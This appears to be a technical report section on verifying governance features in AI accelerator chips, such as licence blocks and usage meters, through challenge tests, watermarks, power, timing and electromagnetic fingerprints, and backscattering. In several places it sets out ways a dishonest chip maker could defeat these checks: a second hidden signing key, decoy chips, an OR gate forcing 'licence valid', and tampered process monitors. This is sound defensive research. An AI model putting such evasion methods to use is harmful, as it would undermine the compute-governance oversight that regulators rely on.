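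Hasan and colleagues tested this on two simulated processors. In the first, which shares the reference design's instruction set but works differently inside, the programs caused 253 of the 304 rarest events, or 83%. In the second, which has a different but similar instruction set, they caused 86 of 101. A 2025 predecessor covered only about ten events, so progress has been fast. But these figures treat each event as a complete trigger. When the trigger was a sequence of events, coverage fell to about 60% in the part of the first processor that fetches instructions. The figures also measure only whether triggers occur, and a buyer would still have to notice an error in the program's output. It would also be hard to find an open design similar enough to a leading AI accelerator to start from.

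Other machine-learning methods look for trojans without trying to activate them. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, a 2026 paper, describes each wire in a netlist with five numbers, such as its distance from the nearest input and output. Software uses these numbers to help flag circuits that look like a trigger. This could help a verifier review a declared design, but it doesn't test the finished chip.

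It is hard to know how well these results would carry over to a real attack. *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann et al., 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, notes that nobody has reported a hardware trojan in the wild. Researchers designed the trojans in these experiments, mostly with two to four trigger conditions, and a competent attacker would probably use more.

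### Questioning a feature whose inputs are known

Most of this difficulty disappears for a governance feature, because the verifier knows the right command and *p*^*q* is therefore effectively 1. There seems to be no public trial of such a test on an AI accelerator, so the procedure below is a proposal.

A feature that holds a private key, such as a location circuit, should sign a fresh random challenge. The verifier generates a 128-bit number on its own equipment just before the test, sends it to the chip and checks the signature with the chip's public key. A fresh number prevents the prover from replaying old signatures. Even if a substitute had stored the signatures for a billion earlier challenges, the chance that the new one was among them would be about 3 in 10³⁰. The verifier should also disconnect the chip from any network, so that a remote machine can't answer for it.

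A licence block holds only a public key, so the verifier tests what it accepts and rejects. The invalid licences should be wrong in different ways, because each way exercises a different part of the circuit:

- A licence with one flipped bit, or with a signature from the wrong key, tests the signature checker.
- A genuine licence for another chip tests whether the block knows its own identity.
- An expired licence tests its clock or usage allowance.
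- A licence that the chip has already used tests its memory, and the verifier should try it again after cutting the power.

Valid and invalid licences should be presented in random order. Each response is either "accepted" or "rejected", so a circuit that ignored the licence and guessed would be right half the time, but it would get 20 in a row right only about once in a million attempts. Separate tests are needed to withhold permission and check that the chip's arithmetic actually stops.

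For a usage meter, the verifier can read the counter, run a program with a known number of operations and read the counter again. Multiplying two square matrices with 4,096 rows each takes about 137 billion floating-point operations by the standard method, so a meter that skipped every second operation would undercount by about 69 billion. The verifier should repeat the test across power cuts and firmware reloads, and with the counter close to its maximum, where it might wrap round to zero. For Petrie's design, the verifier should also restart the chip many times and check that the random numbers guarding against replayed licences never repeat.

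These tests give good evidence about ordinary behaviour. If a block correctly rejects 10,000 randomly chosen invalid licences, the verifier can be 95% confident that it wrongly accepts fewer than about 3 in 10,000 of that kind. But a checker that also accepts licences signed with a second key, known only to the prover, would pass all these tests. To expose it by trial and error, the verifier would have to forge a signature under the unknown key, which a good signature scheme makes practically impossible. Testing whether the feature is unaltered therefore has the same problem as testing for any trojan with a rare trigger, because the tests are very unlikely to activate it.

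MERO and its successors may help a little here if the verifier trusts the netlist. One of Petrie's blocks would have roughly 10,000 gates, assuming four transistors per gate, which is less than half the size of the processor that DETERRENT handled. The block's designer could also make the search easier. The 2023 paper *Design for Trust utilizing Rareness Reduction* proposes designing circuits with fewer rare signals, which makes test inputs quicker to generate and gives an attacker fewer of those signals to build a trigger from. Chakraborty and colleagues found that making five more wires readable in a small circuit raised detection by about 4%. However, both their work and that of Gohil and colleagues assume full access to the internal registers, and designers have good reason to deny access to registers that hold keys. Even with full access, these methods would not find a second key, because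 a trigger that depends on a valid signature has far more than 12 conditions.

### A watermark that also detects tampering

*SIGNED* (2020) describes a method for simultaneously checking whether a chip contains a certain design and whether somebody has changed that design. The method was meant for design firms worried about theft, but checking for a design is close to checking for a governance feature.

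The designer simulates the circuit with random inputs and groups the wires that tend to change at the same time. The designer then picks one wire from each group to sample, preferring wires that change often and depend on many others, and adds a few gates that combine the sampled values into a short digest, for example of four bits. The inputs that change the largest number of sampled wires become the challenges, and the designer stores the correct digest for each. A customer can then apply the challenges to a chip and compare its digests with the stored ones.

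In tests on standard benchmark circuits, the method detected 87.61% of changes that affected as few as five gates. It detected more than 80% of changes that affected less than 0.1% of a circuit's gates, and all changes that affected 0.5%. A four-bit digest added 28 gates to each of the larger circuits. That is negligible in a circuit of 90,000 gates, but signal delay rose by 64% in a circuit of about 1,200 gates.

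Percentages like these are not reassuring for a whole accelerator, since 0.1% of an H100 is 80 million transistors. In a licence block of 10,000 gates, 0.1% is only ten gates, which is a useful sensitivity. A test of the block should also sample the wires just outside it, so that an OR gate overriding "licence valid" would change the digest.

The method has two weaknesses for a verifier. First, it samples wires that switch often, whereas a carefully designed trojan attaches to wires that rarely switch and would probably leave the digest unchanged until its trigger occurred. Second, the method uses no secret, so anyone with the netlist can calculate the correct digest for any challenge. A prover can therefore build a decoy that includes the digest gates and answers every challenge correctly. *SIGNED* lists removal of the added gates as an open weakness and suggests combining the method with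 logic locking, in which a circuit works properly only with the right key.

### What a correct answer proves

A chip with no information about an *n*-bit response has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of guessing it correctly. For *k* independent challenges, the chance of guessing every response is 2⁻ⁿᵏ. A four-bit digest matches by luck 1 time in 16, so a test that uses one needs many challenges, while a single 64-bit response reduces the chance to about 1 in 18 billion billion.

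These tiny false acceptance rates can mislead because they assume the substitute doesn't have the key. If the prover has given the key to a decoy, or to firmware elsewhere in the machine, it will answer correctly every time. Using more challenges or longer responses doesn't prevent this. A strict time limit might exclude a slow substitute, but a prover who designs accelerators can build a fast one.

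A correct signature proves that something within reach of the test equipment can use the key. It doesn't show which circuit computed the signature, or what that circuit controls. An answer from a licence block proves even less, since anyone can obtain the public key it needs.

Attestation, in which a chip signs a report about itself, has the same limit. The report usually contains the chip's identity and a digest of its firmware. The chip can compute this digest because firmware is data in memory it can read. It has no comparable way to read its own wiring, so the report contains nothing about whether a licence signal reaches the arithmetic units. Attestation can extend trust from hardware to software, but only if there is already a reason to trust the hardware.

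A physical unclonable function is a circuit whose answers depend on tiny manufacturing differences instead of a stored key, which ties them somewhat more closely to the physical chip. In the version that Katte and Fernandez describe, each bit of the challenge sets one switch in a chain, so the whole challenge selects two paths through the chain. A signal travels along both, and the answer depends on which path is faster on that chip. The verifier records some challenges and answers in advance and repeats the challenges later. A match is evidence that the same chip is still there, so the test would expose a prover who swapped the chip after inspection. The evidence is weaker if the prover supplied the first set of answers, or if someone has collected enough answers to train software that predicts the rest. A prover can also put a genuine unclonable function inside a decoy.

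## Power and electromagnetic fingerprints compared with trusted chips

A side-channel measurement can reveal a circuit that never affects the chip's outputs, so an inspector can find a trojan without triggering it. But the rest of the chip usually contributes far more to the measurement than the trojan does.

In UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, the formula for a chip's power is

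*P* = (½*CV*² + *QV*) × *f* × *a* + *I*_leak × *V*.

Here *C* is the capacitance that the gates charge and discharge, *V* is the supply voltage, *Q* is the charge that passes directly through a gate while it switches, *f* is the clock frequency and *a* is the switching activity. The terms multiplied by *f* are the dynamic power, which rises with the clock frequency and with how often the gates switch. The rest is static power, which comes from leakage through every gate, including gates that never switch.

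A dormant trojan adds mainly to static power, since little of it switches except the trigger. A licence block adds to both static and dynamic power while it checks a signature, and the verifier can make it run that check on request.

### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed the method that much of the later work builds on. A fingerprint is a statistical description of a chip's side-channel measurements under fixed inputs. The procedure has four steps:

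1. Take a few chips from a batch, run fixed inputs on them and record their power, temperature or electromagnetic emission.
2. Model how much the measurements vary between these chips, and use the model as the fingerprint of the whole family.
3. Take the sampled chips apart layer by layer and compare them with the original masks, to make sure that they were authentic.
4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips and test statistically whether each one fits the fingerprint.

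The sample chips' power and electromagnetic fingerprints have to be measured before a laboratory destroys the chips to establish that they are golden, or trusted. Destroying a few chips then supports a judgement about every other chip in the batch, each of which needs only one measurement. A verifier would have to pick the samples, because a prover could hand over the only chips that contain the required feature.

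Agrawal and colleagues tried this on circuits for AES and RSA, two standard encryption methods. Some of their trojans counted clock cycles, and others waited for a particular value. According to UNM, the trojans ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (Jin and Makris, 2008) gives a range of 0.01% to 1.4% for those in the RSA circuit. The experiments assumed process variation of ±2%, ±5% and ±7.5%.

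All the power traces came from simulation. Agrawal and colleagues call the results preliminary and report that they could detect trojans about 0.01% to 0.1% the size of the main circuit. They say that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to change how they design chips. Jin and Makris, however, consider the method useful when the trojan is fairly large and process variation is fairly low, and warn that a small trojan could escape detection when the variation is ±7.5%.

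Agrawal and colleagues obtained these results by analysing power over time, because comparing total power was not sensitive enough. A power trace lists a value for each moment, and process variation moves many of these values together, since a leaky chip draws more current throughout. They used a statistical technique, the Karhunen–Loève expansion, to separate the ways genuine chips differ from the ways they hardly differ at all. An extra circuit that switches at particular moments can then stand out, even if its total power is far smaller than the difference in power between two genuine chips.

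Fingerprints can also reject good chips. Transistors age, so a chip that has run for several years may no longer match a reference recorded at the factory. Shey, Karimi and colleagues (2019) allow for ageing, process variation and measurement noise in a fingerprint meant to expose stolen designs, including those in which the thief has replaced gates with functionally equivalent ones. A fingerprint sensitive enough to recognise such circuits might also reject a chip whose legitimate designer had made the same replacements in a later version, so the verifier would need a separate reference for each declared version.

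### How far averaging helps

A short calculation shows why process variation matters more than noise. Suppose a verifier measures a chip's power while it runs fixed inputs with the governance feature active. Measurement *i* on chip *j* is

*x*_*ij* = *μ* + *δ* + *p*_*j* + *m*_*ij*,

where *μ* is the average power of the rest of the chip and *δ* is the feature's own contribution, which is zero if the feature is missing. The offset *p*_*j* comes from process variation. It has standard deviation *σ*_p across chips but is the same in every trace from one chip. The measurement noise *m*_*ij* has standard deviation *σ*_m and is different each time.

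Averaging *N* traces from one chip reduces the noise to *σ*_m/√*N* and leaves the offset untouched. The variances of independent errors add, so the average has standard deviation √(*σ*_p² + *σ*_m²/*N*). Dividing the signal by this gives the separation between chips with the feature and chips without it:

*d* = *δ* / √(*σ*_p² + *σ*_m²/*N*).

If, for example, *δ* is 1 milliwatt, *σ*_p is 5 milliwatts and *σ*_m is 10 milliwatts, *d* can't exceed *δ*/*σ*_p, which is 0.2, however many traces the verifier averages. With normally distributed errors and a *d* of 0.2, a test strict enough to pass only 5% of the chips lacking the feature would also fail about 93% of the genuine ones. Averaging over many chips would help, since one mask set normally prints them all, but reaching a *d* of 7 this way would take 1,225 chips even with a perfect reference.

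A verifier who can switch the feature on and off has a much better option. Subtracting the "off" measurement from the "on" measurement of the same chip removes both *μ* and *p*_*j*. What remains is *δ* plus two lots of noise, with a combined variance of 2*σ*_m². Over *N* pairs the separation becomes

*d* = *δ* / √(2*σ*_m²/*N*) = (*δ*/*σ*_m) × √(*N*/2),

which has no ceiling.

| Number of traces, or of on-off pairs | *d* from averaging traces | *d* from on-off pairs |
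|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.71 |
| 10,000 | 0.200 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.200 | 71 |

At a *d* of 7.1, a threshold halfway between the two cases gives false acceptance and false rejection rates of about 1 in 5,000 each, if nobody is imitating the feature. Collecting 10,000 pairs of traces takes 20 seconds at a millisecond per trace.

The calculation assumes that the noise is independent from one trace to the next and that the offset stays constant. Chips leak more current as they warm up, so the verifier should take the "on" and "off" measurements in random order.

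The feature must also be the only thing that changes. Withholding a licence stops the arithmetic, which would change the power far more than the licence block does, so the rest of the chip should stay idle or do identical work in both cases. Even a small side effect matters when *N* is large. If handling the "on" command uses an extra 0.1 milliwatts elsewhere on the chip, a million pairs would produce a *d* of 7 on a chip without the feature.

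Finally, the test shows only that something draws an extra milliwatt on command. To judge whether that is the right amount, the verifier needs an expected value of *δ* from a golden chip or another reference.

When a measurement can't use on-off pairs, testers can reduce *σ*_p by turning off power to other parts of the chip during the test, as Katte and Fernandez describe. If process variation is 5% of the background power, for example, a *σ*_p of 5 milliwatts corresponds to a background of 100 milliwatts. Turning off 90% of that background would raise the ceiling on *d* from 0.2 to 2. Testers can't turn off everything else, though, because some parts depend on each other.

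Testers can also use a chip's maximum clock frequency to predict the offset in its current. Fast chips tend to draw more current, so a slow chip that draws as much as a fast one is suspicious, even though its current alone would look normal.

### Measurements on 45 fabricated chips

Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues tested a related idea in 2010 on 45 chips made with IBM's 65-nanometre process, according to the University of New Mexico. Each chip contained an array of 4,000 test cells, and the experimenters could make a cell draw a small extra current, as a trojan would.

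Each chip had four separate power connections. Aarestad and colleagues measured the steady current through all four, because a trojan draws most of its current through the connections nearest to it. On each of the 45 chips, they took one set of measurements with no trojan, then 90 more with a trojan, one for each combination of nine trojan positions and ten current levels between 8 and 62 microamps. This gave 4,050 sets with a trojan.

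They then plotted the current at one connection against the current at another, for all six pairs of connections, and fitted a line through the trojan-free points. Higher leakage across the whole chip shifts its point along this line, while extra current in one area shifts it away from the line. They counted a point more than three standard deviations from the line in any of the six plots as a detection.

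The resistance of the power wiring also differed from chip to chip, which scattered the points. Each chip had a calibration circuit under each power connection to correct for this, and after the correction more of the trojans fell outside the limits. Uneven leakage across the chip still made detection less sensitive.

The experiment resembles an on-off test, since the reference was the same set of chips with the emulated trojans disabled. This is encouraging for a governance feature, which the verifier can also switch on and off. But the adjustable current used to emulate a trojan is simpler than a working circuit, and the whole array covered only about a fifth of a square millimetre. The calibration circuits are also part of the chip under inspection, so a verifier who distrusted the manufacturer would have to check them.

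### Path delays

A single added gate is very hard to detect from a chip's power consumption, but it may be easier to detect from the chip's timing. The OR gate that makes "licence valid" permanently true sits on the wire carrying that signal, so a change in the signal takes slightly longer to arrive, if it arrives at all. The added delay of a few picoseconds may be a large fraction of one path's total delay, even though the gate is a tiny part of the chip.

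Jin and Makris simulated this with a circuit of about 3,150 gates for DES, an older encryption method. Three versions each had a trojan that altered a signal and added the equivalent of four gates, or 0.13% of the circuit. A fourth version had a 24-gate counter that monitored a signal without changing it. They simulated 990 genuine chips and 200 with each trojan, all with delays that varied randomly by up to ±7.5%.

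The researchers applied 163 test inputs to each chip and recorded the delay at each of 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For every output, a statistical method called principal component analysis condensed the 163 delays into three numbers, so each chip became a point in three-dimensional space. Software then drew the smallest convex shape that enclosed the points for the genuine chips. A chip was suspect if its point lay far outside the shape for any output.

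The method detected every chip with one of the signal-altering trojans. The counter was harder to detect, because connecting it to a wire slows the signal much less than inserting a gate does. Jin and Makris say the method needs further development for trojans of that kind.

For a licence block, the verifier would know which few paths to time, including the one that carries "licence valid". They would need test inputs that make that signal change and a way to observe when the change arrives. The golden chips must also be free of the OR gate. If the designer had put it in the declared netlist, every chip would have the same extra delay, including the samples a laboratory had compared with the masks.

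### Electromagnetic probes and where the feature sits

A supply current measurement covers the whole chip, or one of a few power connections. It also loses detail, because capacitance on the chip smooths out brief bursts of current before they reach the outside. An electromagnetic probe avoids some of this smoothing and can focus on one part of the chip.

The usual probe is a small coil held just above the chip. Changing currents in the chip produce a changing magnetic field, which induces a voltage in the coil. The field of a small current loop falls with roughly the cube of the distance, so doubling the coil's distance cuts the signal to about an eighth. A close coil therefore responds mostly to the circuits beneath it, and a smaller coil can distinguish smaller areas. Tahghigh and Salmani (2026) used a coil 1.5 millimetres across in *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels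 for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection*. They recorded 500 traces from an AES circuit while it encrypted the same text with the same key, with and without an always-active trojan.

To locate a governance feature, the verifier could move such a coil over the die in a grid and record on-off pairs of traces at each point. Subtracting the "off" traces from the "on" traces maps where the extra activity occurs, and the peak should lie above the feature's position in the layout. With 10,000 pairs per point at a millisecond per trace, scanning a die 10 millimetres square in half-millimetre steps would take a little over two hours.

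The map would help show that the feature is present. If firmware on a general-purpose controller were checking the licences instead of a dedicated circuit, the peak should appear above the controller. For Petrie's design, the activity should appear all over the chip, although a 1.5-millimetre coil would cover far more than one block. Measuring over one place also reduces the background. If the coil picked up all of the feature's activity but only a hundredth of the chip's, and the variation between chips shrank in proportion, the ceiling on *d* would rise from 0.2 to 20.

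The feature draws current through power wires it shares with neighbouring circuits, so the strongest signal on an electromagnetic map may come from a wire some distance from the feature's gates. Metal lids and heat spreaders keep the coil away from the die and partly block the field. Small differences in the coil's position also change the signal. This is a serious problem when comparing different chips, but it matters less when comparing the same chip with the feature on and off, because the coil stays still. Using these maps to locate a governance feature is a proposal, and there seems to be no public trial of it on an AI accelerator.

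### Detecting dormant circuits by backscattering

Ordinary probes pick up what the chip emits, so they work only when current flows in the circuit of interest. In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) instead transmit a radio signal at the chip and measure the reflection.

The method works because a gate connects its output either to the power supply or to ground, through different transistors. The two states have slightly different impedance, so they reflect the signal slightly differently. When gates switch at a regular frequency *f*_m, the reflection contains the original frequency plus two weaker components, one *f*_m above it and one *f*_m below. Nguyen and colleagues confirmed this with a ring of memory cells that switched 900,000 times a second. When they raised the rate to 1.2 million, the two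 components moved accordingly.

When a gate switches, its impedance stays changed until it switches again, whereas the burst of current ends almost at once. A longer-lasting change puts more of its signal at low multiples of the clock frequency, where measurements are more repeatable. The tester can also strengthen the transmitted signal or move it to a frequency with little interference, which is why Nguyen and colleagues chose 3.031 gigahertz.

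For detection, they measured the reflected signal at the first 35 multiples of the clock frequency and divided each amplitude by the one before it. Moving the probe slightly farther away weakens all the amplitudes by about the same factor, so the 34 ratios hardly change. In training, they measured a golden chip repeatedly and recorded the mean and standard deviation of each ratio. A later chip counted as having a trojan if

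Σ|*R*_*k* − mean(*R*_*k*)| > Σ sd(*R*_*k*),

where *R*_*k* is the *k*th ratio on the tested chip. With normally distributed noise, a typical deviation is about 0.8 standard deviations, so a genuine chip should usually stay below the limit.

The main experiment used ten circuit boards with field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic the user can configure. Nguyen and colleagues trained the method on one board and tested it on the other nine. On each of the nine, they measured an AES circuit 20 times without a trojan and 20 times with each of three dormant trojans. Each trojan's trigger was 0.27% or 0.28% of the size of the AES circuit. The method correctly classified all 540 measurements with a trojan and all 180 without one.

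In a comparison with an ordinary electromagnetic measurement, backscattering again made no errors. When set to raise no false alarms, the ordinary method flagged 70% of the measurements with an active trojan and only 15% of those with a dormant one. When set to catch every dormant trojan, it raised false alarms on half of the clean measurements.

These are good results, but nine boards are a small sample. Zero false alarms in nine boards is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false alarm rate of up to 28%. The 180 clean measurements would put the rate very probably below 2% if they were independent, but any peculiarity of a board affects all 20 of its measurements.

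When Nguyen and colleagues added a trojan to the source code and let the design software rearrange the circuit, most of the logic moved, which made the change very easy to detect. To make detection harder, they laid out the circuit with the trojan and then deleted the trojan, leaving everything else in place. The clean chip was therefore the one with a small circuit removed, much like an AI chip with its governance feature removed. A verifier would reverse the roles by training on a golden chip that has the feature and looking for chips that lack it. A prover who left the feature out and ran the design software again would probably be easier to catch than one who carefully cut it from a finished layout, but an honest redesign would look just as different from the golden chip.

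The experiments also show that backscattering is likely to miss very small circuits and circuits that don't switch. Halving the number of trigger inputs, which reduced the trigger to 0.15% of the AES circuit, didn't affect detection, but a trigger of 0.08% was much harder to find. Shrinking the payload had almost no effect, because a dormant payload doesn't switch. An idle licence block might be nearly undetectable for the same reason, so the verifier should keep it active during the measurement. Backscattering would probably also miss a single gate with a constant output.

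Nguyen and colleagues say they still plan to test the method with better probes and on chips with fixed circuits, and to find a way to do without the golden chip. They assumed a golden chip so that they could compare the two side channels fairly, but they consider this assumption often unrealistic in practice.

### Watermarks in the power supply

Designers who check a suspected copy for their watermark need to detect it from outside the chip. In *Side-channel based watermarks for integrated circuits*, Becker, Kasper and colleagues (2010) proposed watermarks that designers can detect through a side channel, and reported that detection was easy and reliable.

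A simple watermark has a generator that produces a fixed sequence of ones and zeros, and a few memory cells that draw extra current whenever the sequence has a one. The extra current is far too small to notice in the power trace. But the designer knows the sequence and can multiply each measured value by +1 where the sequence has a one and by −1 where it has a zero, then average the results. If the sequence contains as many ones as zeros, the chip's constant offset cancels. With enough measurements, the watermark's contribution remains in the average while everything unrelated to it tends towards zero.

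This works like the on-off test, but the chip does the switching itself, at clock speed. If each clock cycle gave one measurement as noisy as those in the earlier example, 20,000 cycles would give the same *d* of about 7, and would take a millisecond at 20 megahertz. Attackers can use the same principle. The trojan in Tahghigh and Salmani's experiment uses a similar sequence to spread the bits of a secret key over many clock cycles, so that only someone who can reproduce the sequence can read them from the chip's power consumption.

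*FPGA core watermarking based on power signature analysis* (2006) describes a method that can decode a watermark from a chip's power consumption while other parts of the chip are running. A rule could use this method by requiring every licence block to carry a watermark. In a design with thousands of blocks, each could have its own sequence, and a verifier could check for them one at a time without knowing exactly where the blocks are.

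In *IP Watermark Verification Based on Power Consumption Analysis*, Marchand, Bossuet and Jung call wanted circuits that use trojan techniques "salware", short for salutary hardware. The term covers small circuits that give information about a design's owner or let someone activate a chip remotely. An offline licence block does something very similar to remote activation.

Salware should be hard for an attacker to detect or bypass, because a thief gains by removing a watermark. Hiding the watermark does little for the verifier, who needs it to be hard to forge. The prover builds the watermark generator and can put it anywhere on the chip. Connecting the generator to values inside the signature checker would make forgery harder, because a forger would have to reproduce those values too.

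Software can also produce a watermark without a dedicated circuit. Becker, Burleson and Paar (2011), in *Side-channel watermarks for embedded software*, hid one in a device's power consumption by adding instructions to its program, and could reliably detect it in the power traces. They designed the method to protect software from theft, but firmware on an ordinary controller could similarly produce a pattern that a verifier might mistake for that of a required circuit.

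### Imitations with the same activity

A match shows that something on the chip has the expected activity. Suppose a prover replaces the licence block with a row of memory cells that switch whenever a licence arrives. If the real block draws *δ* and the imitation draws *δ*′, their separation after *N* on-off pairs is *d* = (*δ* − *δ*′)/√(2*σ*_m²/*N*). With the earlier figures and an imitation that draws 0.95 milliwatts instead of 1, 10,000 pairs give a *d* of only 0.35.

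In principle, about four million pairs would raise this to 7. But process variation also affects the feature's own transistors, and subtracting "off" from "on" doesn't cancel that variation. If *δ* varies by 5% between genuine chips, no number of pairs can raise *d* above 1. No test of average power would therefore catch an imitation whose power is within a few per cent of the right value.

The verifier can make imitation harder by comparing the whole power trace. The power a signature checker draws at each moment depends on the numbers it is processing, which depend on the licence. If the verifier sends the same fresh random licence to the suspect chip and a golden chip, the two traces should rise and fall together. A row of switching memory cells would fail this test. To pass, the prover would need a circuit that performs nearly the same calculation with nearly the same gates. If the verifier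 also maps electromagnetic emissions, that circuit would have to be in the right place on the chip.

Fingerprinting can also miss unwanted additions. Jin and Sullivan show in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits* that a designer can hide a dormant trojan from advanced side-channel detection.

The prover's cheapest way to pass tests this strict may be to use a decoy that contains an exact copy of the licence block, which would match the golden chip's power, timing and emissions.

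## Checking without a trusted sample chip

A verifier may be unable to get a golden chip. *LASCA* (Vakil, Behnia and colleagues, 2020) explains that only one or a few foundries can make the most advanced chips, and a buyer may trust none of them. Even if a trusted foundry exists, making a small batch there usually costs too much. A golden chip from one foundry also can't serve as the reference for another foundry's chips, because their manufacturing processes differ. Taking samples apart to authenticate them is slow and requires laboratory work.

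Golden-chip-free methods get the expected measurement from another source, but the verifier still has to trust that source.

### Omissions that every chip shares

The easiest reference to get is the rest of the batch. *A Novel Golden-Chip-Free Clustering Technique Using Backscattering Side Channel* (Nguyen, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2020) applies the reflected-radio measurement to a mixed population of chips. Software groups chips with similar reflections to separate those with a trojan from those without, which can only work if the batch contains both.

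Subtracting one chip's power measurement from another's leaves only the differences in process variation, *p*, and noise, *m*:

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) + (*m*₁ − *m*₂).

Comparing two chips cancels out the feature's contribution, *δ*, whether it is 1 milliwatt in both or zero in both, and comparing more chips wouldn't help. This is a serious gap, because a dishonest designer who leaves the feature out of the layout leaves it out of every chip made from that layout.

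A batch can contain chips with and without the feature if the foundry has a second mask set, or if someone blows different fuses on different chips. Clustering could then reveal two kinds of chip, but not which kind has the feature. If a prover had put the feature in only 5% of the chips, to show inspectors, a rule that treated the largest cluster as normal would flag the chips that have it. Clustering is more useful for extending a laboratory's findings on a few random samples to the rest of the batch. This works if all the chips form one cluster and the measurement is sensitive enough to detect the feature's absence.

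Logic tests avoid the problem of shared omissions, because the tester can work out the right answer from the declared design. Side-channel testers can do something similar if they can predict the measurement from that design. Averaged over many chips, the gap between the measurement and the prediction is then

*x*_measured − *x*_predicted = (*δ* − *δ*_declared) + *e*,

where *e* is the error in predicting the rest of the chip. Unlike noise, *e* is much the same for every chip, so averaging doesn't remove it. If the rest of the chip draws 100 milliwatts and the simulation predicts 98, *e* is 2 milliwatts, which is enough to hide the absence of a 1-milliwatt feature. A prediction therefore has to be very accurate, or the verifier has to find a way to correct it.

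### Simulation corrected by process monitors

In *Hardware Trojan detection through golden chip-free statistical side-channel fingerprinting*, Liu, Huang and Makris (2014) correct a simulation with measurements of simple test structures called process control monitors. Foundries already use these structures to check how a production run turned out. Some are on the die, and others are in the kerf, the strip between dies that the saw destroys when it cuts up the wafer. The method works roughly as follows:

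1. Simulate the trusted design many times with slightly different process parameters, and record what the monitors and the chip's fingerprint would be each time.
2. Use these results to learn how the fingerprint depends on the monitor readings.
3. Measure the monitors on the real chips, and predict the range of fingerprints that genuine chips from this production run should have.
4. Estimate the rare values at the edges of that range with a statistical model of the tails, and draw a boundary around the trusted region.
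5. Measure each chip's fingerprint, and treat the chip as suspect if it falls outside the boundary.

The tail model in step 4 matters because simulations produce few extreme chips. With normally distributed fingerprints, only about 3 in 1,000 simulated chips lie more than three standard deviations from the mean. A verifier who wants to reject fewer than 1 genuine chip in 10,000 therefore can't reliably set the boundary from 1,000 simulated chips alone.

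This line of research tested fabricated chips. In *Hardware Trojans In Wireless Cryptographic Ics*, Liu, Jin and Makris (2013) measured 40 chips that TSMC had made in its 0.35-micrometre process, which was already old at the time. According to a project description on Grantome, a database of research grants, the chip combined an AES circuit with a radio transmitter and came in one clean version and two with trojans. *Hardware Trojans in Wireless Cryptographic ICs*, a dissertation that includes the method with process monitors, reports that measurements from fabricated chips verified all its methods.

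The project description also explains why fingerprints can expose a trojan whose effect is smaller than process variation. An attacker has to encode leaked data systematically to be able to read it, which gives the transmissions a statistical structure that process variation doesn't produce. The on-off test of a governance feature works for a similar reason.

The method still requires trust in the declared design, the model of the manufacturing process and the monitors. Cutting the wafer into chips destroys any monitors in the kerf, so the verifier must either have someone measure them at the foundry first or rely on the foundry's own readings. A foundry that left out the feature could also alter the monitors to indicate a less leaky process, which would make the chip's lower power consumption look normal.

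Vakil and colleagues raise two technical objections. A trojan must be large to change a chip's power noticeably, so the method would miss one made of a few gates. There are also few monitors, and they show only roughly how the manufacturing process has affected each type of gate and each layer of wiring. The first objection matters less for checking that a governance block of 10,000 gates is present than for detecting an OR gate that overrides it.

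### Spectra predicted from the design

*Hardware Trojan Detection Through Chip-Free Electromagnetic Side-Channel Statistical Analysis* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) instead predicts a chip's electromagnetic emission. According to Tahghigh and Salmani, the method simulates a trusted hardware description to produce a reference spectrum, which is the expected strength of the emission at each frequency. The tester then compares the chip's measured spectrum with this reference.

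*Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) classes this method among those that depend on a golden reference, which makes sense if a trusted design counts as one. Tahghigh and Salmani object that the method needs an accurate model and access to a design that the tester trusts. They also point out that He and colleagues activated the trojans in advance, which nobody could do with an unknown trojan in a chip already in use. The first objection applies fully to a governance feature, but the second hardly applies, since the verifier can activate the feature on command.

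A verifier may be able to use a less accurate model by predicting only the difference in power draw between "feature on" and "feature off". The on-off measurement removes the rest of the chip from the comparison, so the verifier needs an accurate model only of the required block and the wiring that supplies it. In the earlier example, a 2% error in simulating the whole chip was 2 milliwatts, twice what the feature draws. A 2% error in simulating the feature alone would be 0.02 milliwatts. Nobody seems to have tried this on an AI accelerator.

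### Comparing a chip with itself

Self-referencing compares a region of a chip with another region of the same chip, or with itself at another time, instead of with a golden chip. Subtracting one measurement from the other cancels much of the process variation, as in an on-off test.

Comparing regions of the same chip suits accelerators, which contain many copies of one circuit. Petrie's design would add ten thousand identical licence blocks. If 500 were missing, a verifier who could measure small enough areas should find that the areas without them draw less power than the others while the remaining blocks check a licence. But if all ten thousand were missing, every area would look the same, and the comparison would not reveal that they were gone.

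Comparing moments is useful against sequential trojans, which wait for a series of events. Hoque, Narasimhan and colleagues (2017) address these in *Golden-Free Hardware Trojan Detection with High Sensitivity Under Process Noise*. Suppose a tester brings a chip back to the same declared state and repeats the same inputs. Every declared gate should then switch as it did before. A hidden counter will have moved on in the meantime, so it may switch differently, and the difference between the two power traces will show this:

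*x*(*t*₂) − *x*(*t*₁) = *h*(*t*₂) − *h*(*t*₁) + noise,

where *h* is the hidden circuit's contribution. The tester has to know the design well enough to restore the state of every declared register. A hidden circuit that does the same thing each time cancels out, so the comparison misses it.

A usage meter is itself a counter, so the verifier could look for its activity in this way. An ordinary binary counter flips two bits on average when it adds one, but it flips 33 when it passes from 2³² − 1 to 2³². A verifier who knows the count could check whether steps like that one cause more switching than ordinary steps on the same chip. The verifier knows from the design that each chip should show this difference, so the test could reveal the omission even if every chip lacked the meter. A decoy meter that counted correctly would still pass, and a designer could defeat the test by using a counter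 that flips the same number of bits at each step.

### Delay models learned from suspect chips

Vakil and colleagues assume that the foundry has inserted the trojan in every chip, so comparing chips with each other would not reveal it. Their method, LASCA, compares each path's measured delay with the delay predicted from the trusted layout.

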